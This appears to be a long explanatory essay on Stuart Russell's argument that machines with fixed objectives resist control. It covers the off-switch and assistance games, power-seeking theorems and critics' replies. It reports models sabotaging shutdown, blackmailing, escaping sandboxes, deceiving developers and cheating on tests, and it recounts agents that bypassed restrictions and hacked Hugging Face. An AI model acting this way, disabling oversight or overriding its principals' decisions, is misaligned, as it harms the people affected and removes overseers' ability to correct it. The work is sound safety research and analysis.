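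At first the system makes things better. If it were too weak to get beyond the second row, its designers would be pleased and have no reason to doubt the objective. A stronger system goes further and undoes the gain. In the last step it gives up all the remaining diversity and well-being, 2 units in total, to add 0.14 to its score.

The machine behaves this way because it treats anything outside the objective only as a source of resources. As long as an omitted feature is above its minimum, the machine can raise its score by lowering that feature a little and using the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove from this that if the machine settles in a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum.

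The loss in the table is modest because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. The main theorem covers worse cases and has two conditions. First, for every level of value u, the set of possible states worth at least u must be compact, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are a common reason for this to hold. Second, some omitted feature must be able to sink low enough. If both conditions hold, then for any level of value, however low, the machine eventually takes the world below it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the guarantee fails without the compactness condition.

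This is good support for the Midas story, but the theorem describes a machine that optimises without limit and an objective that never changes. No real system has optimised without limit, and companies often change objectives. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* is therefore also an argument for limiting a machine's optimising power, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists it among works that discuss doing so to reduce the risk.

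Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is for the machine to hold constant every feature that the objective omits. Any rise in a suitably chosen score is then a real gain, but the machine has to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. The second is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals. This guarantees improvement for a while if the machine doesn't waste resources, if the objective always names the features that matter most at the moment, and if the machine changes the world slowly relative to how fast people react. If the machine may be wasteful, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately.

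Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that people can revise the objective only if the machine doesn't interfere. Russell's example of the coffee robot is meant to show why a machine might interfere.

### The coffee robot and its off switch

Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 10 points and that the robot succeeds 99 percent of the time if it stays on. There is a 5 percent chance that somebody will switch it off first. If the robot leaves its switch alone, its expected value is

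0.95 × 0.99 × 10 = 9.405

Suppose it can instead disable the switch at a cost of 0.1 points, perhaps because this takes a little time. Its expected value is then

0.99 × 10 − 0.1 = 9.8

The robot disables the switch because 9.8 is more than 9.405. It would switch itself off if that were the best way to deliver coffee, so its choice doesn't come from a fear of being off.

A working switch gives the robot a 5 percent chance of losing 9.9 expected points, which lowers its expected score by 0.495 points. The robot will therefore disable the switch whenever it loses less than 0.495 points in total by doing so. It already loses 0.1 points by disabling the switch, so an engineer can make it leave the switch alone by adding a penalty of more than 0.395 points.

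The threshold depends on the task's value and on how likely people are to intervene. For a task worth 1,000 points it would be 49.5, and if the chance of a shutdown were 50 percent it would be 495. An engineer who doesn't know these numbers in advance could set an enormous penalty.

Deciding which actions to penalise is harder. A robot that would lose a million points for disabling its switch could still make a shutdown less likely by locking the kitchen door, staying out of reach or assuring its owner that everything is going well. The engineer could penalise anything that makes a shutdown less likely, but that would include doing the job properly, since people seldom switch off a robot that works well.

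In *Human Compatible*, Russell calls this the loophole principle. He argues that if a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, people will generally be unable to write prohibitions that stop it from doing that or something equivalent. He compares such prohibitions to tax law, which governments have been rewriting for thousands of years while taxpayers keep finding ways around it. A penalty added to a fixed objective can be as incomplete as the rest of the objective.

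The loophole principle is a generalisation from experience, and it has exceptions. A chess program with a final check on legality will never make an illegal move, however much it would gain from one. Engineers can sometimes do the same with an off switch by putting it where the machine cannot affect it. This protects people as long as the engineers are right about what the machine can affect. Russell doubts they would be right about a superintelligent machine. In IEEE Spectrum he writes that people can no more "just switch it off" than they can beat AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. In both cases the winning move is easy to describe, but a stronger opponent is working to prevent it.

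### How many objectives have this effect

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines how common the coffee robot's incentive is across all the objectives a machine might have.

They used Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of decisions made in sequence. Each process consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function assigns points to the states. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more points.

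Suppose a robot can go to a kitchen, a garden or a workshop, or let somebody switch it off, and it stays forever in whichever state it picks. The rewards for the four states are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and the robot always picks the state worth 4. Being switched off is worth 4 in six of the 24 possible arrangements, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other 18. If there were 99 places to go instead of three, avoiding shutdown would be optimal in 99 percent of arrangements.

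Turner and colleagues proved more general versions of this. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it roughly by how well an optimal machine in a given state would do on average across many reward functions. Under certain conditions on the environment, an action that leaves the machine every kind of option another action does, and some more, tends to give the machine more power and tends to be optimal. Here "tends" means that if one shuffles any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favour the action with more options as favour the other.

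According to another theorem, machines that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time tend to end up in whichever part of the environment has more ways to carry on indefinitely. A machine that is off has only one, so reward-maximising machines tend to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, a ghost that catches the player ends the game, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

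The theorems are correct, but they apply to real machines only with qualifications. Shuffling the rewards treats every arrangement as equally important, whereas designers choose rewards deliberately. A designer who gave the highest reward to the switched-off state would get a robot that switched itself off. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but add that it may be hard to find rewards that avoid the problem. The theorems also cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the machine can observe completely. Real systems see only part of their surroundings and rarely find the best policy. A machine that keeps its options open also doesn't necessarily take options away from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal machines would gather resources at the expense of others, but they didn't prove it.

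*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) later removed one of these limits by extending the results from optimal policies to a wide range of ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of the outcomes. In all of them, changing a setting, such as the reward function, can point the machine at different outcomes. Since there are more outcomes to aim at when the machine has power, most settings lead it to seek power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies this to trained systems, but only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". Critics of Russell's argument have questioned whether today's systems do that.

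### Whether machines need a will to survive

The best-known objection is that Russell and others have projected human drives onto machines. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay in Scientific American, that people confuse intelligence with the urge to survive and dominate. They say evolution gave humans both, but machines did not evolve and will have no such urge unless somebody builds it in. The psychologist Steven Pinker has likewise complained that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

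Russell replies in IEEE Spectrum that nobody needs to build in a survival instinct, because "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead". He has the stronger argument on this point. The coffee robot prefers 9.8 to 9.405 without any such instinct, and the theorems of Turner and colleagues, who wrote partly in response to the charge of anthropomorphism, don't assume one either.

LeCun and Russell continued the argument publicly on Facebook that autumn. Russell described a toy problem in which fetching coffee is the only source of reward, a person might switch the machine off, and the machine has a button that disables the person. He said an optimal machine would press the button however small the chance of being switched off. This is right if pressing the button carries no penalty. If the penalty is 0.1 points, as in the example above, the machine presses it only when the chance of shutdown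 is more than about 1 percent.

LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. He said that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that only incompetent ones would leave themselves no way to add new terms to the objective when the machine did something unforeseen. He argued that society does much the same to people through education and law. He also thought that a second machine, built solely to stop a dangerous one, would win if it had similar computing power.

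By this stage, Russell and LeCun both accepted that a bare objective such as "fetch the coffee" creates a bad incentive in a powerful machine. Their disagreement had shifted from instincts to whether competent engineers would notice what the objective left out and fix it in time. LeCun's proposal resembles the regular revisions that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied and has the same weakness. If somebody changes the robot's objective from coffee to tea, less coffee will arrive, so a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has as much reason to prevent the change as to prevent a shutdown.

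LeCun could still be right if engineers correct machines while they are too weak to resist, and if the lessons apply to stronger machines. Russell doubts that competence is enough. The engineers who built social media were neither foolish nor incompetent, but they still gave their systems an objective with a large omission.

### Whether an intelligent machine would be so stupid

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, questioned whether a machine could be intelligent enough to outwit humanity and yet lack the common sense to see that people didn't want what it was doing. She raised this objection in a 2019 New York Times essay responding to *Human Compatible*. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she supports it by arguing that human intelligence is bound up with emotions, bodies and culture. She finds no support in psychology or neuroscience for the idea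 that pure rationality could be separated from these and then given any goal.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has made a similar objection, which Russell answers in IEEE Spectrum. Brooks says that a program couldn't be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell replies that the machine may understand those problems perfectly well, but if they aren't part of its objective, "they are none of its concern". A tax adviser can likewise know exactly what lawmakers intended and still use a loophole.

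Russell relies here on the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. In Russell's example, making a self-driving car better at driving won't cause it to start refusing addresses divisible by 17.

This answers Brooks, but a weaker form of Mitchell's objection still holds. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and a possible combination may still be unlikely. Developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing, and the models pick up much of what people leave unsaid. A model asked to fetch coffee as soon as possible doesn't need a separate instruction to avoid running anybody over. It may have absorbed some concern for people's safety along with an understanding of what they mean. Whether it has,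 and whether that concern would last under pressure, depends on its training.

### Whether language models have a fixed objective

For language models, the most serious objection is that they may not maximise anything. In the standard model, a chess program calculates which move leads to the best score. Developers of a language model instead use a score during training, to adjust the billions of numbers inside the network so that answers like the successful ones become more likely. The finished network contains the habits that earned high scores, but not necessarily the aim of earning them.

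Turner, who had proved the theorems about optimal policies, argued for this view in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). If he is right, one can't predict a trained model's behaviour by asking what would maximise its reward, and his theorems don't directly apply.

This weakens Russell's derivation, but it only partly helps his critics. Anyone could work out how the coffee robot would be dangerous because its objective was known, but people can't do this for a model with a mixture of habits and partial goals that nobody chose. A model can also resist correction without maximising anything forever, if it treats an obstacle as something to get round during a particular task. Developers now train models on long tasks and reward them for success, which could encourage that habit.

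### What AI systems have done

The first evidence came from staged tests. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, gave models mathematics problems and told them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in seven of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it.

In June of the same year, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which its researchers put 16 models from several companies into fictional offices. In one scenario, a model with access to company email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. In another scenario, which Anthropic called extremely contrived, many of the models cancelled an emergency alert and left an executive to die in an overheated server room. This was probably one of the tests behind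 Russell's December 2025 testimony.

The researchers had left the models no harmless way to get what they were after, so the 96 percent is not a forecast of what office software will do. The models may also have treated the story as fiction. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it thought it was in a test. A contrived test can show that a model is capable of a kind of behaviour. Researchers can also change one detail at a time to find out what makes the behaviour more common, and compare models under the same conditions.

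In July 2026, models caused real harm in a situation nobody had staged to provoke it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models' hacking skills with fewer safeguards than its products have. It intended the models' many running copies, or agents, to work separately and without internet access. The agents got round both restrictions, exchanged messages through an improvised channel, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model did most of this. OpenAI describes the episode as a "warning shot" and writes that the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed".

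The agents were mostly trying to pass the test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it looked impossible. Most had already obtained the expected answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they had read about the test online and believed the grader also checked how they had found the answer. The grader OpenAI used made no such check, and the attacks didn't raise their scores.

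This is the Midas problem on a small scale. The test rewarded a correct answer and left out the rule against breaking into other people's computers, a rule anybody setting an exam would take for granted. The agents also collected passwords, information and access that might be useful later. Russell's argument and the power theorems both predict this of machines pursuing almost any difficult goal.

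The agents' written reasoning is also relevant to Mitchell's objection. One agent noted that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to the goal of finding a solution. Another hesitated to run unauthorized code but went ahead when a fellow agent told it to. In these cases, understanding the problem wasn't enough to prevent it, as Russell had argued against Brooks. But other agents called what was happening unethical and refused to join in, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. Mitchell's idea that concern comes with understanding describes those agents fairly well.

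The agents also did not behave like machines with a single fixed objective. Some dropped their own tasks to help the group, and some got in each other's way. But they constantly reasoned about the grader, which suggests that training can produce something close to the pursuit of a score. This seems to be a strong but inconsistent habit, which is less than Russell's argument assumes but was still enough to cause a serious break-in.

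The incident is weaker evidence about resistance to shutdown. In early July, OpenAI's security staff rebuilt the system the agents had been using for messages, which erased the messages. Within days the agents had found another way to communicate. They were restoring something useful to them, much as the coffee robot would. But OpenAI doesn't describe them as trying to avoid being shut down. When its staff understood what was happening, they began stopping the tests and later quarantined the research model.

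The staff took a long time to reach that point. An internal team had noticed some of the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the problems in early July didn't know how significant these were. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was unaware of the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The company had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. It estimates that the system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. The independent research groups METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so most of what the public knows about the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI.

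OpenAI's response is close to what LeCun recommended in 2019. The company paused some of its training and is adding terms to the objective. Its graders now assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, and they reward a model for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. OpenAI also found that, in a version of the hacking test, models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. A staged test can measure a difference like this, but the result doesn't show that the new terms are complete, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

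Two months later OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it had done worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within its authorised limits and whether it accurately reported what it had done. These two kinds of failure are worse together because a model that exceeds its instructions and hides the fact is harder to correct.

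The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, also had problems. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes simulations in which AISI found that the model made unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, for instance by creating fake identities to deceive developers. The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment testing, said it also attacked targets it had stated were real.

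The withdrawal shows that a company can still detect a bad tendency and act on it, even at some loss to itself. No one has reported that the model did anything to prevent the decision. But OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so their safety will depend on whether further training removes the tendencies or only hides them from the tests.

Anthropic has reported a large improvement in a related tendency. Its researchers put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems, and counted how often the models used passwords or files from outside it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1 percent. Kovacs (2026),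 in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, also notes that the new model is better at finding security flaws, so Anthropic didn't get the lower figure by making the model less capable.

A rate of 3.1 percent is still high for a system that people run many times. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one breach in 100 such scenarios would be about 96 percent. But Anthropic designed the scenarios to make a breach easy, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary use. Evaluation awareness may also explain part of the fall. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after the incidents in hacking tests.

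Even so, the fall of more than 90% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 fits LeCun's view that engineers can find bad behaviour and train it away. Russell's argument is about machines that could prevent this retraining, and nobody has reported a model that could do so.

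## Whether machines unsure of human wishes would stay controllable

Russell thinks people could keep control of superhuman machines if designers stopped giving them fixed objectives. A machine that was unsure what people wanted would have a reason to ask questions, accept correction and let people switch it off. In *If We Succeed*, Russell calls this uncertainty crucial to building provably beneficial machines of any level of intelligence. He treats the standard model, in which objectives are fixed, as a special case that is suitable only when people can specify everything that matters among the things the machine can affect, as they can in chess.

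### The three principles

Under Russell's three principles, the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is at first uncertain what these are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. He uses "preferences" to mean how a person would rank complete futures, including gambles between them, so they cover far more than the task at hand. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, a 2020 podcast interview, he compares the first principle with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, one of which requires a robot to protect its own existence. Russell thinks that law is unnecessary, because a machine that works only for people will keep itself in working order whenever that helps them. The machine might also refuse some requests, such as tying people's shoelaces for them, because people don't want to become helpless in the long run.

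The behaviour a machine could learn human preferences from includes commands, permissions, inaction and even the novels people write. Russell suggests that the machine could form a general picture of those preferences from books and then refine it for each user. It would have to be ready to revise its interpretation of what people do. Somebody who presses buttons at a cash machine and takes the money seems to be making a withdrawal, but if they then do it again in front of a camera, they are probably acting in a film.

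### The assistance game

Russell and three colleagues turned these principles into mathematics. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined what researchers now call an assistance game. It has two players, a person and a machine, and these parts:

- a set of states the world can be in
- a set of actions for the person and another for the machine
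- the probability that each pair of actions leads from one state to another
- a set of possible preferences, of which the person has one, called θ
- a reward function, which gives the value of each state and pair of actions to a person with preferences θ
- the probability of each starting state and each θ
- a discount factor, which can make later rewards count for less

The game starts with a randomly chosen state and a random value of θ, which describes what the person wants. The person knows θ and the machine doesn't, though both know how likely each value was. At every step, both see the state, each chooses an action, and both receive the same reward. The machine therefore does best by learning what the person wants and helping them get it. It doesn't adopt the person's desires, so a robot that sees someone wanting coffee in the morning should fetch it for them rather than start wanting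 coffee itself.

One example in the paper shows why the person has a reason to teach the robot. Alice needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and her robot initially thinks every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Alice makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

If θ is 0.52, Alice slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, she would make two of them, worth 1.04. A robot that assumed she was simply working efficiently would conclude that θ was between 0.5 and 1, guess 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she made one of each instead, her own work would be worth only 1, but the robot would conclude that she valued the two about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. She would lose 0.04 from her own work and gain 3.2 from the robot's. Older methods of learning from behaviour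 assume that people act as if nobody were watching, so they don't account for people choosing actions to teach the robot.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a very small assistance game to revisit the problem of the coffee robot, which gains by disabling its switch. The machine is considering an action whose value to a person is U. It doesn't know U, but it has a belief about how likely each value is. It can do one of three things:

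- act at once, bypassing the person, which is worth E[U], the expected value of U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off

Suppose the person knows U and chooses correctly. They allow the action if U is positive and press the switch if it is negative, so the result of waiting is U or 0, whichever is larger. Its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so its average can't be lower than either alternative:

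E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is strictly better whenever the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if it is 99 percent sure that the action is good.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes Rob, a software assistant deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob treats the booking's value to Alice as equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10, the middle of that range. If Rob waits for Alice's decision, there is a 60 percent chance that she will approve, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18. The extra 8 points come from the bad bookings that Alice prevents, which have a 40 percent probability and an average value of −20.

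The coffee robot loses points when somebody switches it off, whatever their reason. Rob also learns something from being switched off, because Alice presses the switch only when the booking would be bad for her. Rob would learn nothing about her wishes from a power cut, so it would still have a reason to guard against one. If Alice pressed the switch at random, Rob would have a reason to guard against that too.

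### When people make mistakes

Real people sometimes approve things they will regret and refuse things they would have enjoyed. Suppose Alice makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 30 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 18 − 26e

Booking at once is still worth 10, so Rob stops waiting when e exceeds 8/26, or about 0.31. Alice would have to be wrong nearly a third of the time, which seems a comfortable margin. It shrinks quickly as Rob becomes more confident:

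| Rob's belief about U | Value of booking at once | Value of waiting | Rob stops waiting if Alice's error rate exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 − 26e | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 − 41e | 1.2% |
| 5 to 15 | 10 | 10 − 10e | 0% |

The middle case comes from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), a philosophical critique of the game, and also shows that a machine can take people's answers into account without obeying them. If e is 2 percent and Alice refuses the booking, Rob calculates a 15.5 percent chance that she would still like the hotel. She would gain 45 on average if she liked it and lose 5 on average if she didn't, so booking despite her refusal has an expected value of about 2.8, and Rob books it.

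A machine is sometimes right to ignore people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. Neth accepts that Rob's reasoning is sensible if it starts from a sensible prior, meaning its belief before it sees any evidence. But the game was supposed to keep people safe without anyone having to write down their wishes correctly. If Rob obeys only when its prior is right, designers have to get the prior right instead, and Neth suspects this is just as hard.

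The 1.2 percent threshold makes machines look more wilful than they would usually be, for two reasons. One is that it treats large and small mistakes as equally likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, and give the probability that Alice approves as

1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

Here e is about 2.718, and β measures how unreliable Alice is. If β is 10, she wrongly refuses a hotel worth 5 to her 38 percent of the time, but one worth 40 only about 2 percent of the time. With such errors, Rob in the middle row would keep waiting until Alice got about 8 percent of her decisions wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that this error pattern is usually unrealistic too. It solves the game for any belief the machine holds and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice always depends on just five statistics.

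The other reason is that Rob can do little harm, since an unwanted hotel would leave Alice at most 10 points worse off. Suppose instead that a machine assigns a 99 percent chance to a plan being worth 10 points and a 1 percent chance to it doing 500 points of harm. Acting is worth 4.9 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 14.9e, where e is the rate at which people err, so the machine waits unless people err more than about a third of the time. It is far more confident than Rob, but it also defers far more because a mistake would do so much more harm.

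Neth discusses an example from *Human Compatible*, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. Neth worries that a confident machine would go ahead without asking. The machine would probably ask if it gave even a small probability to people hating an orange sky. If its designers had left that possibility out of the prior, it would not have this reason to ask.

Rob will also stop asking if the time and irritation each question causes Alice outweigh the benefit of waiting. That benefit is 8 points in the original example but at most half a point in the middle row, so Rob would stop asking there over a much smaller burden on Alice.

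### When the machine has learned enough

In the last row of the table, Rob has learned that U lies between 5 and 15. Booking and waiting are both worth 10 if Alice never makes mistakes, because she would approve every time. If she makes any mistakes, Rob does better by not asking. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a machine that knows U exactly does best by waiting only if the person is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reports a matching result with a different model of human error.

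Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them correct it, because they know something it doesn't. But it has an even better reason to find out what they know. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer and can pursue its conclusions over their objections. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the machine in their game can learn about U only from the person's decision about the switch. They warn that a machine with other sources of information might disable the switch, study those sources and then decide for itself what to do.

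Whether this is dangerous depends on whether the machine has learned correctly. If Alice really would enjoy the hotel, she loses nothing when Rob books it without asking, and she avoids the risk of refusing it by mistake. People need an off switch most when a machine is confident and wrong, but Rob can't tell that case from the harmless one because Rob is equally confident in both.

### When the designers make mistakes

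*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a constructed example of a machine that is unsure what people want but still ignores them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute funded the work.

The machine in the example chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The person's θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is really worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign. A machine with this error calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action no matter what the person recommends. The error coincides with a θ of 1 in 5 percent of cases, and the person loses 50 points in each. Even if they got the maximum of 2 points in all the others, the average result would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6, and they would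 be better off without the machine.

Adding an off switch that the machine may choose to obey doesn't help, because being off is worth 0 and the faulty machine calculates that carrying on is worth at least 2. The machine is uncertain about θ, as Russell recommends, but the mistake is in the formula, which it treats as certain.

Carey then considers a switch that the machine cannot disobey. The person can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it doesn't comply. This is worth 1 in the 90 percent of cases where the machine works properly and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But if a faulty machine can reach its goal in a way that keeps anyone from pressing the switch, it will do so. Engineers could give the machine a large reward for being off, but then a machine that works properly would shut down too and be useless. They could also make the reward for being off equal to its expected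 reward for carrying on. The machine would then leave the switch alone if avoiding it slightly reduced its reward, but would avoid it for even a tiny gain, such as being able to use the switch's parts for something else.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell had already proposed a test for faulty models in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017). A machine would obey every order for a trial period and check how well it could have predicted those orders. If its predictions were poor, its model of the person would probably be wrong, and it should go on obeying. Carey replies that a broken machine might pass. If it can't tell a good action from a similar bad one, it could see the person choose what looks like the same action every time, predict this perfectly, and then do the bad one forever.

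Carey thinks designers should add a small shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors, with code simple enough for engineers to verify. The system should have no reason to remove the module and a slight reason to keep it. He isn't rejecting the whole approach, and considers it "quite feasible" to describe such a system as a player in an assistance game. Engineers can prove things about a small module without predicting what the rest of the machine will do, as they can with the legality check in a chess program. It is harder to ensure that a much more capable system never finds a way round the module.

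Researchers have largely accepted Carey's point. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites Carey's warning that uncertainty doesn't guarantee corrigibility unless designers specify the uncertainty appropriately. Similarly, Russell wrote in 2022 that a machine solving an assistance game is never worse for people than no machine, but only under assumptions about its prior, including which preferences the prior allows for.

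Russell's design therefore still requires people to get something exactly right. Helping people is itself a fixed objective, and designers also have to supply a prior and a theory of how behaviour reveals preferences. The design still improves on the standard model, in which a coffee robot given the wrong reward function can't recover from the error, because a machine with a broad prior can recover from many wrong guesses about what people want.

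### Whether a machine would always want to learn

Neth also raises an objection that would apply even if people never made mistakes. The proof that Rob should wait resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, who showed in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Good assumed that the decision-maker maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly when evidence arrives.

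Designers might not want the first of these, preferring a cautious machine that gives extra weight to the worst possible result. Such a machine can have reason to avoid evidence that might mislead it. Exact updating is so hard computationally that real machines will have to approximate it. Neth argues that if a machine gives any probability to updating wrongly, it should refuse free information in at least one situation. He concludes that anyone trying to prove an AI beneficial must either make strong assumptions about how it reasons, which make the proof possible but may not be true of real machines, or make weaker assumptions, which prove very little.

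This objection seems less serious than the one about misleading signals. Neth shows that such situations exist, but not that they are common, and a machine that makes small errors in updating might encounter one very rarely. He replies that one failure could be enough if the machine can do something irreversible. This reply is reasonable for superhuman AI, but it applies to every safety measure that lacks a proof.

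### When each side sees only part of the situation

The off-switch game also assumes the person knows everything relevant to the decision, but a superhuman machine would often know things the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens in that case. Russell was a co-author, so this criticism comes from his own research group.

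In their main example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant obtains some code, which is either legacy or modern, and only the assistant can tell which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
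|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for permission. A person with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average of 3 and −5 is −1. A person with version 2.0 should agree, because the average of −1 and 5 is 2. Since each version is equally likely, the expected value is 1.

They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits for permission only when the code is modern. The person still gives permission only when the version is 2.0. The results are 3, −1, 0 and 5, an average of 7/4. The assistant bypasses a perfectly rational person whose goals it fully shares, and this makes the person better off. The person can now also infer from a request for permission that the code is modern.

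The machine can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Garber and colleagues found that giving the person more information can sometimes make the machine defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if the person can see only the first digit. If the person can see the whole number, the assistant does best by running one type of code without asking, and the expected value rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send short messages can also make it wait less. In one family of games, a single extra message turns an assistant that always waits into one that almost never does.

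The one reliable remedy in these games is for the assistant to tell the person everything it has observed, after which it can always leave the decision to them. This is easy when the only fact in question is the type of some code, but a superhuman machine might have observed more than anybody could read. People would have to rely on its summaries, and in the game at least, a summary doesn't guarantee that the assistant will defer.

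None of these assistants is harming anyone, because Garber and colleagues assume that both players have exactly the same goals. Their examples show that even with shared goals, an assistant can act for a person's benefit without staying under that person's control. Designers who want both may have to accept a somewhat less useful machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had found a similar trade-off in 2016. A machine more uncertain than the evidence justifies is easier to correct but does less good, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

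### Attempts to build such machines

Russell has acknowledged that much remains to be done. When he spoke to 80,000 Hours in 2020, he had just finished the fourth edition of his textbook. He tells students in the opening chapters that the standard model is wrong, but the technical chapters still use it because the methods to replace it didn't exist. He hoped to fill much of that gap in the next few years.

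One difficulty is that people's actions often don't reflect their preferences. Russell points out that somebody who loses at chess has made a mistake, but a machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would conclude that they wanted to lose. Preferences also change, so it isn't clear whether a machine should serve the preferences a person has today or those they will have in ten years. If it serves the later ones, it might gradually change the person into somebody easier to please. And most actions affect several people who want different things.

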